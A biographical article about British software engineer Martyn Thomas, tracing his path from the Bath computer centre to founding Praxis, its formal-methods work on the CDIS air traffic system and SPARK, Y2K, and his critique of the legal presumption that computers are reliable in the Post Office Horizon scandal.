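# Martyn Thomas: a career in software engineering, from Praxis to Gresham College

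## From university computing to the founding of Praxis, 1969 to 1983

Martyn Thomas (born 1948) is a British software engineer. In 1983 he and David Bean, a friend from university, founded Praxis, a company in Bath that wrote software for industry and government and used mathematics to check its correctness. The company became internationally known for rigorous work, according to Gresham College's profile *Martyn Thomas*. Thomas later became a consultant, an expert witness and an adviser to public bodies, and from 2015 to 2018 he was the first Livery Company Professor of Information Technology at Gresham, a London college that gives free public lectures.

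By the 1970s computer scientists had developed ways to prove properties of programs, but most commercial programmers did not use them. Thomas's career matters mainly because at Praxis he tried these methods on projects for paying customers with deadlines. He then spent decades telling governments and the public why he thought the rest of the industry should do the same.

### A small specification

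A safety-critical system, such as air traffic control, is one whose failure can injure or kill people. A specification states what a program must do and is written separately from the program. Formal methods use mathematical notation to write specifications and check software against them, so that an engineer can prove the software has the properties it should.

Take a program that accepts two whole numbers, a and b, and returns the larger one, m. Its specification could be:

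m ≥ a, and m ≥ b, and (m = a or m = b)

The last part is needed because without it, a program that ignored a and b and always returned the biggest number the computer can hold would meet the specification. Suppose a programmer writes "if a ≥ b, return a; otherwise return b". This could be checked by testing, but if each number takes up 32 bits, there are 2^64 possible pairs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years. It can also be checked by reasoning. If a ≥ b, the program returns a, so m equals a and is at least as big as both numbers. Otherwise b is bigger, the program returns b, and the same argument works with the letters swapped. Every pair falls into one of these two cases, so the program always meets the specification.

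Real systems are far harder than this, but the case for formal methods is the same. A program can be in too many states for anyone to try them all. Praxis (1987) explained to its clients in its annual review why the mathematics would look strange to other engineers. Bridge designers use the mathematics of continuous functions because they deal with quantities that vary smoothly, while software engineers use set theory and logic because computer systems consist of discrete parts.

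### From biochemistry to compilers

Thomas came to computing indirectly. He grew up in Salisbury, where his father was an analyst at Porton Down, the government's chemical defence laboratory. His father wanted him to be a scientist, and his mother wanted him to be a doctor. In 1966 he started a biochemistry degree at University College London (UCL), a possible roundabout way into medicine. He calls biochemistry a dreadful choice in Archives of IT's *Martyn Thomas CBE* (2018), a long oral history interview. He gave the interview between 35 and 50 years after the events, and his memory is the only source for the details of his student days and first jobs.

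In his final year Thomas took a course in computing and numerical analysis from Paul Samet, who ran the college's computer centre. Students had to spend a week learning the programming language FORTRAN before they could join. Thomas loved it. One of his first programs worked out the odds of the different hands in three-card brag, a gambling game he often played. It dealt hands at random and counted what came up.

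He graduated in 1969 meaning to become a patent lawyer, and began studying law part-time. He needed an income, and Samet offered him a one-year research job. Six months later Samet made him a permanent member of the group that looked after the mainframe, an IBM 360/65. It crashed several times a week and sometimes several times a day. After each crash the operators printed out the contents of memory, a "dump", and left it on Thomas's desk. He traced the fault from the dump using IBM's source code for the operating system, which the centre kept on microfiche. Then he either told IBM what to fix or patched it himself. By his account the crashes fell to one or two a month. He partly credits biochemistry, which had taught him to think about how the parts of a large system interact.

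Thomas took his next job at a week's notice. The technical university at Delft, in the Netherlands, had agreed with IBM to write a new compiler for the language ALGOL 60, because IBM's own was very slow. (A compiler translates a program into instructions a machine can run.) UCL had promised Delft an expert on the operating system, but the colleague who was due to go pulled out, and Thomas went instead. He spent about two years travelling between London and Delft. Writing a compiler is a good way to learn what a specification is for, because the language is defined before the compiler is written, so a compiler that departs from the definition is wrong.

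In 1973 he applied to Logica, a software house where Bean was working, and to Standard Telephones and Cables (STC), a subsidiary of the American company ITT. Logica turned him down, but STC hired him to help design its first computer-controlled private telephone exchanges, the switches that connect calls inside an office. There he learned about the ideas he built the rest of his career on.

The first was a method by the American Doug Ross, whose consultancy SofTech had sent an engineer, Bob Monk, to work with the STC team. Ross's structured analysis and design technique, or SADT, starts with a single diagram of what the whole system does. Each box stands for one function and is broken down in a more detailed diagram of its own, until the pieces are small enough to build. Thomas taught the method to other ITT companies. It gave teams a disciplined way to divide up a problem, but the boxes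 are labelled in ordinary words, so nobody can prove that a detailed diagram carries out the function named in the box above it. Thomas describes the method as only semi-formal.

SADT had originally been called "structured programming", which was also the title of a 1972 book by Ole-Johan Dahl, Edsger Dijkstra and Tony Hoare. Thomas found the book while reading around the subject, and it went much further. In his part of it, Dijkstra argues that testing can reveal errors but can never show that none are left. He proposed building programs from a few simple structures, each with a matching form of argument. For a choice between two actions, the programmer reasons case by case, as with the larger of two numbers above. For a loop, which may run any number of times, the programmer uses mathematical induction, showing that a property holds at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves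 it, so it must still hold at the end. Someone who writes the program with the argument in mind can check it piece by piece. Thomas thought these techniques extraordinarily powerful, and from then on he wanted any team he joined to work as formally as it could.

### The regional computer centre at Bath

Thomas got his own team at a new computer centre in Bath. British universities at the time obtained their machines through the Computer Board, a government body that lasted from 1966 to 1988. Swansea University's *The Computer Revolution and Us* traces the Board to a report by a committee under the physicist Brian Flowers, which wanted decent computing at every university. Five institutions in south-west England and south Wales already shared their computers over a network, and they won the Board's backing for a joint South West Universities Regional Computer Centre with a new mainframe, the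 2980, from the British manufacturer ICL. Thomas thinks Bath got the centre partly because it worried the bigger universities less. The University of Bath said more bluntly, in the speech for his honorary doctorate, that Bath had the least influence and so the least chance of hijacking the enterprise.

Around 1975, Thomas and Bean applied separately for jobs at the centre and were interviewed on the same day. Both were hired, Bean to run the operating systems team and Thomas to run the compilers and utilities team. The panel learned only afterwards that they knew each other. The new machine arrived with so little software that, as Thomas remembers it, the centre could run nothing on it for the first year and a half. His team instead used ICL's own computer at Bracknell through a remote terminal, where they struggled to get decks of punched cards through with two telephone lines open at once.

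FORTRAN came first, because most researchers used it. Many also used ALGOL W, a descendant of ALGOL 60, but it would not run on the new mainframe, so they asked for ALGOL 68 to replace it. ICL had no ALGOL 68 compiler, but Thomas found that most of one already existed. A compiler usually has a front end, which turns the programmer's text into an intermediate code, and a code generator, which turns that code into instructions for a particular machine. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a government laboratory at Malvern, had written a front end for an older range of ICL computers, and Oxford University had begun a code generator. Thomas persuaded ICL to pay for a finished product, and ICL insisted that it match the company's other compilers in every respect, including the manuals and the format of the error messages. He managed people at all three sites and spent a lot of time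 driving between them.

The Bath team then wrote a second ALGOL 68 compiler, for the University of Bristol's Multics computer. Few people ever used the language, which had a reputation for difficulty, though Thomas still thinks it beautiful. He learned from the work that a university group could write software to a manufacturer's standard, and that a customer would pay for software the university needed anyway. So, as he rose to systems manager and then deputy director of the centre, he took on outside contracts and hired about half a dozen people on two-year terms to carry them out. This was contrary to the trend at the time. According to the University of Bristol's account of its own computer centre, British universities were ceasing to write compilers and operating systems around 1980, and much of the effort was going into networks.

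After a review of the Bath centre's funding, Thomas was told to close down the commercial work. He told Archives of IT that he has never fully understood why, but he thinks the decision was political and believes the centre's director, Jim Brookes, thought so too. The contracts let Bath add staff and gave it money to spend as it chose, and the computer centres at the other universities faced awkward questions about why they weren't doing the same.

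The University of Bath gives a more mundane reason, that the contracts were now large enough, and of a kind, to risk diverting the centre. Both explanations could be true, since the same people could easily have worried about diversion and resented Bath's independence. When the interviewer asked Thomas whether anyone had complained that he was putting commercial work ahead of the universities, he replied that they might have, but that he didn't remember it. The political explanation rests on Thomas's memory, and the one colleague he names as agreeing with him later invested in Praxis. The university's account is not neutral either. It comes from a speech in Thomas's honour, which leaves out the order to close and presents Praxis simply as a spin-out that he led.

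Thomas had promised his staff that he would always renew their contracts if they wanted to stay. By his account, he wrote to the Computer Board offering to run a commercial organisation that would draw on computer centres across the country and bring them income, but got no reply. He asked the University of Bath to take the group into its own computing service, but it declined.

### Starting Praxis

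Bean had meanwhile gone back to Logica to run office systems at a subsidiary, Logica VTS. The subsidiary's word processor won a Queen's Award in the year covered by the group's annual report (Logica, 1983). He and Thomas had often talked about starting a software house. They agreed in principle and began to plan, and then Bean announced that he had resigned and that they were starting in two months.

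Praxis opened in July 1983 in one rented office on the Bath campus. Thomas thinks five of the six people working for him took the risk of joining him. They brought their unfinished contracts, which the university was glad to give up because it no longer had anyone to do the work. One was for a FORTRAN compiler for ICL's Distributed Array Processor, an unusual machine that interested the military. Another was for a compiler for ELLA, a language from RSRE for describing the design of computer chips. In the 1987 review, however, Praxis said its first project was helping ICL provide the UNIX operating system on its mainframes. This was probably the first contract the company won for itself, after the ones it inherited.

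Contracts made the business plan believable, but the company also needed cash for desks and for salaries before any customer paid. The founders and Brookes put in some of the money. They sought the rest through a government scheme that covered part of the risk of bank loans to new companies. Bean's bank, which Thomas thinks was Barclays, agreed to lend but withdrew at the last minute because its head office had suspended such loans while it reviewed their results. Thomas then rang his own bank, Coutts, which was also the Queen's bank. He had been a customer since his student days, when the Co-op refused him a cheque guarantee card and a friend told him nobody asked for one with a Coutts cheque. He says Coutts had never made a loan under the scheme but arranged this one in a week.

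Thomas is the only source for that story, though the company's later records are consistent with it. Praxis (1991), the company's annual report for that year, listed Coutts as its bankers and Brookes as the owner of 10.8 per cent of the ordinary shares. Thomas held about a quarter and Bean slightly less. New recruits could also buy about £50 worth of shares, and the company lent the money to anyone who didn't have it. Thomas presented the accounts at monthly staff meetings, where employees, who were also shareholders, felt free to ask hard questions.

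Thomas attributes Praxis's rapid growth to ICL, which had won research projects under the Alvey Programme, the government's scheme for advanced computing, but could not find the staff to do them. He says ICL committed to giving Praxis £2 million of work a year for five years. The connection with ICL is beyond doubt, but the sum is hard to reconcile with the accounts. Praxis reported revenue of £2.9 million for the year to June 1987, up 50 per cent, which puts the previous year's revenue from all clients at about £1.95 million. So ICL cannot have been paying £2 million a year by then. The figure may have been a ceiling that Praxis didn't reach, or Thomas may be remembering a total for the whole five years, which would fit the early accounts better.

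The founders hired a group of new graduates straight away and taught them ALGOL 68 and structured programming. Thomas puts the staff at 22 to 24 by the end of the first year, 47 a year later and over 70 the year after that. He was speaking from memory, but the company's records agree reasonably well with these figures. Praxis gave its size as 25 when it appointed Chris Miller as full-time quality manager, some time before mid-1986, and it welcomed its hundredth member of staff in February 1987.

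## How Praxis built software, and how well it worked

Thomas wanted Praxis to treat testing as a safety net. Nobody can try all the states of a real system, he told Archives of IT, so testing misses most of the errors, and a team that relies on it can't promise any particular level of quality. But every instruction in a program has an exact meaning, so the program is a mathematical object that engineers can reason about. Binary code is too detailed for this, so they have to work down from the specification in steps, showing that the design implements the specification and that the code implements the design. By the time they start testing, they should expect to find no errors, and if they do find one, they should be shocked and go back to fix whatever let it through.

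Thomas said that even a one-line program can hide an integer overflow that would be a nightmare to find. An overflow happens when a result is too big for the space the computer has set aside for it. If a line adds two 32-bit whole numbers that can be negative, the largest result that fits is 2,147,483,647. Adding two billion and one billion should give three billion, but on many machines the answer comes out as −1,294,967,296. A tester who tries only values up to, say, a million will never see this error. Trying all 2^64 pairs of inputs would take centuries, as it would for the program that picks the larger of two numbers. An engineer who reasons about the line can work out that the sum is sure to fit whenever both numbers lie between zero and a billion, and then check that the rest of the program never supplies anything outside that range.

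Proof has its own limit, because it shows only that the code meets its specification. If the customer needed the difference between the two numbers and the specification asked for the sum, the proof would go through and the program would be useless. Jones and Thomas (2020), in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, call it a huge challenge to argue that a specification meets its users' needs, and they don't claim that formal methods solve it. (Cliff Jones, a computer scientist, helped to develop one of the notations that Praxis used.)

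Praxis had a version of this problem with SHOLIS, a system that works out whether a helicopter can safely carry out a manoeuvre from a ship in a given sea and wind. Its engineers specified SHOLIS mathematically and proved properties of the code, but a few problems still turned up late. *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully* (Amey, 2004), a conference address by a Praxis engineer, explains that some of them involved requirements outside the mathematical model. For example, the notation could not express the requirement that SHOLIS keep working while someone pulled out and replaced circuit boards.

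### Quality, weapons and chip design

In 1986 Praxis became the first independent software house to have all its work certified under BS 5750, a British quality standard that later became ISO 9000. Thomas gives much of the credit to its quality manager, Chris Miller. Certification meant that the company followed documented procedures, so it is better evidence of discipline than of good software.

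Because nearly all the staff held shares, they expected a say in which jobs the company took. According to Thomas, they debated weapons work endlessly and decided to refuse it because they wanted to build things that did some good. Then they had to decide what a weapon was. Martyn Ould, the technical director, wrote a classification that reached about seven pages. It collapsed when a colleague who had been in the Navy said that, in his experience, the system that planned the menus on board was certainly a weapon. The company did not refuse all military work. SHOLIS was for naval ships, and the Ministry of Defence was among the users of ELLA, the chip-design language the Bath team had brought with it.

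ELLA let an engineer describe a circuit as text and study how it would behave before anyone made the chip. It came with tools for transforming designs and proving things about them. Several British chip makers used it, and Thomas thinks it won Praxis a Queen's Award, shared with the government laboratory at Malvern that had invented ELLA. Praxis later sold this part of the business, which led to its first redundancies. The work fitted Thomas's view that chip designers already reasoned about their products before making them, and that only software people thought it acceptable to build something, test it and fix whatever broke.

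Praxis acquired much of its skill in formal methods from Standard Telephones and Cables (STC), where Thomas had learned structured analysis in the 1970s. STC's research laboratory had since trained over 200 engineers in VDM, the Vienna Development Method. In VDM, an engineer models the information a system holds using sets and similar structures, then defines each operation by what must be true before and after it. When the management changed, two of the laboratory's specialists, Tim Denvir and Mel Jackson, moved to Praxis and brought a European Commission contract with them. Praxis dropped structured analysis and adopted VDM, and later Z, a similar notation from Oxford.

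Jones and Thomas say that most groups used these notations only for small, critical components. Praxis used them to describe what whole systems should do.

### CDIS, from bid to service

The biggest test was CDIS, an information system for the controllers who handled traffic at London's airports. It showed them arrivals and departures, the weather, the state of airport equipment and other supporting information. Radar was a separate system. The customer was NATS, then part of the Civil Aviation Authority, and it required CDIS to work 99.97 per cent of the time, which allows a little over two and a half hours of failure a year. The contract was worth more than Praxis earned in a year, and Thomas told Jones over dinner that he had "bet the company on VDM".

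While preparing its bid, Praxis turned NATS's requirements into a VDM specification. Suppose staff need to be able to change the runway shown for a flight. To define that operation, an engineer has to decide what happens if the flight isn't on the list or has already left. An English document can leave such things out without anyone noticing. Thomas told Archives of IT that Praxis sent NATS over 200 detailed questions about gaps and conflicts in its requirements, and he believes this deeply impressed the customer. The history he wrote with Jones gives the figure as "over 100". Either way, Praxis knew much more about what it was promising than a bidder normally would.

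Once the company had the contract, its engineers needed more than one notation. They had planned to use diagrams of data flows at the top level and VDM underneath, but the diagrams didn't make clear what the flows meant. They then specified the whole system in VDM, but VDM couldn't deal with performance, screen layouts or simultaneous events. The final specification had three parts. A dialect of VDM covered the main functions, pictures and state diagrams covered the screens, and a notation called CSP covered processes that run side by side. The specification came to 1,200 pages and the design to 2,000. Readers struggled to get an overview of the three parts together, and the mathematical part had too few comments in plain English.

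The best-known story about the project concerns the network that linked the computers. It used two token rings, in which computers take turns to transmit by passing round a permission called a token. Praxis wanted to prove that the network could not deadlock. A deadlock happens when two parts of a system are each waiting for the other, so neither can continue. It may need an exact coincidence of timing, so a network can pass its tests and still freeze years later. The engineers described the network in CCS, a notation for communicating processes, but could not get the proof to work. They asked computer scientists in Scotland for help, who showed them that their mathematics was correct and that the protocols, which came partly from IBM, could deadlock. Praxis fixed the fault before anyone had seen the network deadlock.

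Praxis delivered CDIS in 1992, and controllers began using it in the autumn of 1993. The system ran on nearly 100 computers. Praxis gave a warranty to repair serious defects free of charge, probably for ten years. Thomas gave that figure to Archives of IT, and it also appears in Hall (2019), a career summary by Anthony Hall, the chief designer of CDIS, but Thomas's history with Jones mentions five years. The warranty was possible because both sides had agreed a precise specification, which let them tell a defect from a change of mind. The warranty lapsed if NATS made its own changes to the software.

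Thomas thinks NATS made only one claim. He says it also called Praxis back several times because CDIS failed so rarely that the operators forgot how to restart it and needed retraining.

### What the fault records can establish

In *Using formal methods to develop an ATC information system* (1996), Hall concluded that formal methods had helped Praxis build the right system, and build it correctly, at no extra cost. In *Formal Methods*, a survey from the same year, Clarke and Wing put the system's defect rate at about 0.75 per thousand lines of code, two to ten times better than the published figures for other projects and for comparable air traffic software. Hall belonged to the working group behind the survey, so this evidence is less independent than it looks.

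To its credit, Praxis then gave its records, with NATS's agreement, to two outside researchers, Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton, who published their analysis in 1997. They counted 185 changes to the delivered code by June 1994, or about one per thousand lines. This is a little worse than Hall's figure, which covered only the first 16 months, but it was still excellent by the standards of the time. Finney (1998) examines their data in detail in a thesis at City University in London.

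To find out whether formal methods were responsible, the researchers compared the parts of CDIS that Praxis had designed formally with the parts it had designed informally.

| | Formal design | Informal design |
|---|---|---|
| Changes due to faults before delivery, per thousand lines | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Faults found in unit testing, per module | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Changes after delivery, per thousand lines | 0.58 | 1.61 |

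The two kinds of code needed almost the same amount of correction before delivery, but the informally designed code needed nearly three times as many changes in service. Formal design is only one possible explanation for this difference. Praxis used it for the most critical modules and assigned them to its best developers. The informal code included the user interface, where people notice faults quickly. The teams also differed in size, and everyone worked in a company that cared unusually strongly about quality. Pfleeger and Hatton found no quantitative evidence that formal design alone produces better code. In the university lecture slides *Empirical Software Engineering*, Tian (2014) calls the study "inconclusive, but some indications".

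The comparison also couldn't measure the effect of a formal specification, because both kinds of code were written from the same one. All the code was unusually simple, with modules that depended little on each other, however Praxis had designed them. The researchers thought the specification was probably the reason, but this isn't proven, since good engineers may write simple code anyway.

The fault records from CDIS don't fit well with Thomas's account of testing. Of the faults that Praxis found before delivery, reviewers caught 340 by reading the code, unit tests caught 725, and system and acceptance tests caught about 2,200. So about two-thirds were found at the stage where Thomas thinks an error should come as a shock. The contract also required tests that ran every statement in the program. Praxis proved very little, because it gave up its plan to prove that the designs of the most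 critical modules matched their specification when the two turned out to have such different structures. CDIS is therefore good evidence for combining precise specification with heavy testing, but much weaker evidence on whether proof can replace most testing.

British Aerospace ran a smaller experiment that came closer to isolating the effect of formal specification. Two teams built the same device, a gateway that sorts messages by security classification, and only one used VDM. The engineer who wrote the formal specification asked the customer about 60 questions, compared with about 40 from the other team's engineer, and noticed an exceptional case missing from the original requirements. The conventional team discovered the omission only when its program failed the other team's tests. The experiment was tiny, and the engineers who did the later design work had different levels of experience.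 But it supports Thomas's claim about the CDIS bid, that writing requirements in mathematics makes people ask about things they would otherwise have assumed.

### Cost and skills

Customers worried that all this would be slow and expensive. In the 2000s Praxis sometimes charged as much as 50 per cent more than the standard daily rate. Much of the effort also comes at the start of a project, before the client can see anything working, and Jones and Thomas admit that this made clients hard to convince. Praxis argued that careful early work saves much more later. On CDIS, requirements, specification and design took 3,100 of about 15,500 working days, or a fifth of the effort. NATS asked for changes hundreds of times, and the engineers could trace each one from the specification to the code it affected.

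Amey's more striking example is the mission computer of the Lockheed C130J, a military transport aircraft. He says its software cost a quarter of what Lockheed had expected because it passed its tests, avoiding the usual expensive cycle of repairs and retesting. Praxis was defending methods it sold, and the saving is measured against a forecast, which is a weaker comparison than a second team doing the same job. Still, savings of this kind are plausible because testing takes up so much of the budget for flight software.

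Praxis taught VDM and Z in four days, after one day on the mathematics of sets and logic. This was enough for a computer science graduate to start reading a specification. Writing a good one took longer and needed experienced colleagues nearby. Clients didn't have to learn the notation, because Praxis used what it had learned from the formal specifications to rewrite the English ones, which became shorter and clearer. Amey adds that the mathematics is easier than the kind aircraft designers use every day. He argues that aeronautical engineers packaged their difficult mathematics in tools that less senior staff could use, while the software industry decided the mathematics was too hard and stopped using it. He has a point, but in the early 1990s such tools barely existed for VDM and Z, so Praxis's engineers had to do much of the checking by hand.

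Evidence that its methods worked didn't always bring Praxis sales. The US National Security Agency was nervous about formal methods and asked the company to build an experimental access-control system called Tokeneer. The agency found no faults in it and said the team was the most productive it had ever seen, but placed no further orders. Thomas also recalls a NATS meeting about a later system, where somebody objected to giving the safety regulator mathematical proofs because the regulator might then always expect them.

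### SPARK

Praxis acquired tools for checking code in 1994, when it bought Program Validation Limited. Bernard Carré had founded the company to develop his team's work at Southampton University, where they had built software for analysing programs. The software first handled part of the language Pascal and later Ada, a language designed for the US Department of Defense. In 1987 Carré and Trevor Jennings defined SPARK, a version of Ada without the features that make programs ambiguous or hard to analyse. Programmers add contracts to their code stating what each piece requires and guarantees, and the SPARK tools check the program against those contracts.

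A contract for the addition described earlier might look like this in modern SPARK:

```
function Add (A, B : Integer) return Integer
  with Pre  => A in 0 .. 1_000_000_000
               and B in 0 .. 1_000_000_000,
       Post => Add'Result = A + B;
```

The line marked "Pre" is a condition that any code calling the function must meet. "Post" is a condition that must hold when the function returns. Without running the program, the tools have to prove that the sum inside the function can't exceed two billion, so it always fits in 32 bits. They also have to prove that the rest of the program never calls the function with a number outside the permitted range. If they can't prove one of these, they report it, and the programmer has to find out whether the code is wrong or the proof needs more information.

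The C130J software used SPARK while Thomas was still at Praxis. He left in 1997, when the part of the company that did this work changed owners, and its best results came afterwards. One was a system that issued security certificates for the Multos smart card, with SPARK in its most sensitive parts. Amey reports 0.04 defects per thousand lines, about a twentieth of the rate Hall gives for CDIS. The systems were too different for a fair comparison, but the quality of Praxis's work had clearly not declined after its founder left.

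The most prominent successor to CDIS was iFACTS, which the company, later renamed Altran UK, built for NATS with a specification in Z and code in SPARK. *Going Large with Formal Methods on iFACTS*, a presentation by Chapman, one of the system's engineers, describes how iFACTS helps controllers at Swanwick, who handle an average of 5,500 flights a day. It predicts aircraft paths, warns of possible conflicts and manages flight details electronically. Thomas had no part in building iFACTS, though Praxis had won NATS over as a customer with CDIS. SPARK is also used in software for Rolls-Royce's Trent jet engines. As of 2026, AdaCore, which makes tools for Ada programmers, maintains SPARK.

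## The sale of Praxis, consultancy and public work

In 1992 Praxis delivered CDIS, the air traffic system on which Thomas had bet the company. At the end of that year he and the other shareholders sold Praxis to Touche Ross, a large accountancy firm.

Thomas thinks Touche Ross first approached Praxis in about 1989. It wanted a company of roughly Praxis's size to take over its programmers and become its software division. Praxis would talk to anyone who asked about buying it, because it always learned something. Thomas and his colleagues could stay small and specialised or join a firm with clients all over the world. They thought Touche Ross would let them spread proper software engineering much more widely.

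They also needed the money, because Britain was in recession and Praxis would probably have had to make people redundant without it. Thomas told Archives of IT that the founders had been commercially naive and thought of profit as a bit of a dirty word. They owned the most shares, so building up reserves felt like enriching themselves. Praxis had also taken venture capital in 1988, and Thomas found the investors a serious irritation.

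Touche Ross soon became Deloitte & Touche, which merged its consulting businesses internationally. Thomas and Bean became partners in the new group, but the Americans dominated it. The group told Thomas to close the critical systems division, which did the safety work and employed the specialists in formal methods. By his account, the partners feared that if an air traffic system failed, they would face an enormous claim in an American court.

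Thomas is the only source for the partners' reasons, but their fear was understandable. The division was small, and its profits could never have covered the cost of a serious accident. The partners also didn't understand its methods, so they couldn't judge how unlikely an accident was.

Thomas persuaded Deloitte to let him sell the division instead, and in 1997 he found a buyer in Altran, a French engineering consultancy. Deloitte agreed on condition that he didn't go with it. He says he wishes he had never sold Praxis and had found a way through the recession. But the company might not have survived, because it had small reserves and depended on contracts as large as CDIS.

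Deloitte kept the commercial side of the business and soon stopped using the Praxis name. Altran merged its part with another consultancy in 2004 to form Praxis High Integrity Systems, which became Altran Praxis in 2010 and later Altran UK. In 2018 Altran UK was the only company Thomas knew of that would still give the kind of warranty Praxis had given on CDIS. The French group Capgemini bought Altran in 2020, and the business is now part of Capgemini Engineering.

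### The year 2000 problem

Deloitte made Thomas responsible for advanced software engineering worldwide, a job he describes as pretty notional. It then asked him to lead its international work on the year 2000 (Y2K) problem.

To save memory, programmers had often stored only the last two digits of a year. In 1999 a program could work out the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 99 to get 34. In 2000 the same program would subtract 65 from 0 and get −65. It might then stop, reject the record, or ignore the minus sign and treat the person as a pensioner. Some programs also left out 29 February 2000, because the programmers knew that years divisible by 100 are not normally leap years but had forgotten the exception for years divisible by 400.

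Each mistake was easy to correct once found. Programmers could store all four digits, or tell the program to treat 00 to 29, for example, as 2000 to 2029. But date calculations were scattered through millions of lines of old code, and often nobody had written down which dates a program was supposed to handle.

Thomas says he hadn't realised how serious the Y2K threat was until he took the job, and then strongly advocated urgent repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that consultants had exaggerated the danger to make money. In a 2017 Gresham lecture, *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas argued that so little went wrong because so many people had fixed their systems in time.

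Some of the missed faults did harm. At a hospital in Sheffield, a program used in screening for Down's syndrome miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them wrongly received low-risk results. Engineers elsewhere had set clocks forward before the date and seen systems fail.

The best counterargument is that countries such as Italy started late, spent far less and also had few serious failures. They bought much of their software from international suppliers who had already repaired it, and they could fix minor faults as they appeared. The danger was real, but their experience suggests that Britain and America spent some of their money checking things that would have been fine. Thomas had sold Y2K services for a living, which gave him unusual knowledge of the problem and a reason to defend the work.

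He left Deloitte before the date arrived. He had seen bullying in the consulting group and thought it cared too much about money. At a meeting in America he proposed that the group measure the value it added to its clients' businesses, and perhaps charge a percentage of that value. The other partners refused to discuss the idea, so he flew home and resigned. Some accounts date his departure to 1997, but a short biography from RVS, a computing research group in Bielefeld, gives 1998, the year he set up his own consultancy.

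### Expert witness and adviser

Gresham College's *Professor Martyn Thomas CBE* lists Network Rail, NATS and the National Bank of Australia among the consultancy's clients. Thomas also became an expert witness in large lawsuits over failed software projects in Europe and Australia.

In a typical case, the customer says the supplier delivered a system that doesn't work, and the supplier says the customer kept changing its mind. The expert has to reconstruct what happened from contracts, specifications, change requests, test results and emails, then help the court decide who was at fault. Thomas had more than 750,000 documents to deal with in these cases. Paralegals organised them, but he had to know the project well enough to withstand cross-examination that could last days. He came to admire the judges, who could look as if they were doing a Sudoku and then ask the question he wished he had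 thought of. By 2018, aged about 70, he had given up the work because it was too intense.

By his count, Thomas had served on a few dozen government committees since about the late 1970s. He chose ones that might be influential, hoping to improve software quality and bring good ideas from universities into industry. He later joined the board of the Serious Organised Crime Agency, which needed someone with technical knowledge to help oversee a modernisation of its computers and the secret technology used in its operations.

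He also joined the board of the Health and Safety Laboratory, in Buxton, whose scientists investigate major accidents. They could stage vehicle crashes, and they reproduced the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot to find out how it had happened. When a government review recommended merging the laboratory into its parent, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Thomas applied to join the HSE's board to protect the science, and he later chaired the committee that oversaw it. He thought the HSE's great strength was combining basic research with evidence from individual accidents.

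Thomas received a CBE in 2007 for services to software engineering. He is a Fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering and of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), and has chaired the IET's policy panel on information technology. The IET's predecessor, the Institution of Electrical Engineers, gave him its Achievement Medal for computing and control.

### What counts as evidence

Also in 2007, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?* Thomas was a member of the committee that wrote the report, and he edited it with Lynette Millett and the committee's chair, Daniel Jackson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

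The committee argued that nobody should call a system dependable without explicit evidence. It asked developers to state exactly which properties they claim for the system, and under what conditions, and to support each claim with evidence in an argument that other people can check. It also said that developers need expertise, because no set of rules can determine which methods will suit every system.

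For a radiotherapy machine, engineers can check the claim that "no patient receives more than the prescribed dose", whereas "the software is reliable" is too vague to check. The claim about the dose depends on the program, the sensor that measures the beam, and the screen where staff type in the dose. The developers have to state their assumptions about the sensor and the staff, show that these are reasonable, and show that the program keeps the dose within the limit whenever the assumptions hold. The committee called the whole argument a dependability case.

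A quality certificate such as BS 5750, which covers only a company's procedures, can't replace a dependability case. Testing is essential, but it usually can't supply enough evidence on its own. If a system fails at random at an average rate of λ times an hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 99 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 hours, engineers would have to run it for about 46,000 hours, or just over five years, without a failure. For one failure in a billion hours, a target sometimes set for critical aircraft systems, they would need about 525,000 years.

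The committee also said that nobody should consider software dependable if the supplier disclaims responsibility for its failures. Thomas had already accepted that responsibility at Praxis, with the warranty on CDIS.

The committee's approach has two difficulties. The first, which the committee acknowledged, is that there was little good data on how often software fails or which methods prevent failures, so developers often have to rely on judgement when they choose their evidence. The second is that people can write a safety argument without thinking hard about safety. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. This doesn't refute the committee,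 which wanted independent experts to be able to challenge the argument, but it does mean that asking for a dependability case achieves little unless somebody competent reads it and is free to reject it.

### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts have taken nearly the opposite approach since 2000. They presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

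Before then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred computer output from a trial unless the party relying on it could show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the output. The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law, proposed repealing the section in 1997. Lawyers increasingly saw the requirements as cumbersome, according to *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable* (Marshall, 2020). The courts fell back on an old rule that mechanical instruments were presumed to be in order unless someone showed otherwise, and the Commission took "mechanical instruments" to include computers.

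The rule did great damage in the Post Office Horizon scandal. Horizon, the accounting system in Post Office branches, came from ICL, Praxis's most important early client, which by then belonged to the Japanese company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, prosecutors inferred that the subpostmaster who ran it had stolen the money. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people using data from Horizon, which turned out to be faulty.

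A defendant could in theory challenge the presumption, but needed evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that the people accused had no way to get that evidence.

It also didn't help them that Horizon worked most of the time. Suppose an accounting system handles five million transactions a day, and an error in one in a million makes money seem to be missing. The system is right 99.9999 per cent of the time but creates five false shortfalls a day. If thieves cause another five, half of all the shortfalls are false. (I chose these numbers for simplicity; they are not Horizon's.) Prosecutors look only at the shortfalls, so the system's overall reliability is very weak evidence of whether a particular defendant is guilty.

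Thomas co-wrote three papers against the presumption. The first, *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* (Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues, 2020), also criticised section 69 and concluded that neither rule reflects how software behaves. Section 69 required proof that the computer was "operating properly", as if it must be either working or broken. But a program can give correct answers for years and then a wrong one for an unusual combination of inputs, and its users may not notice. Section 69 could also be easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, and a Post Office manager could probably have given similar evidence about Horizon.

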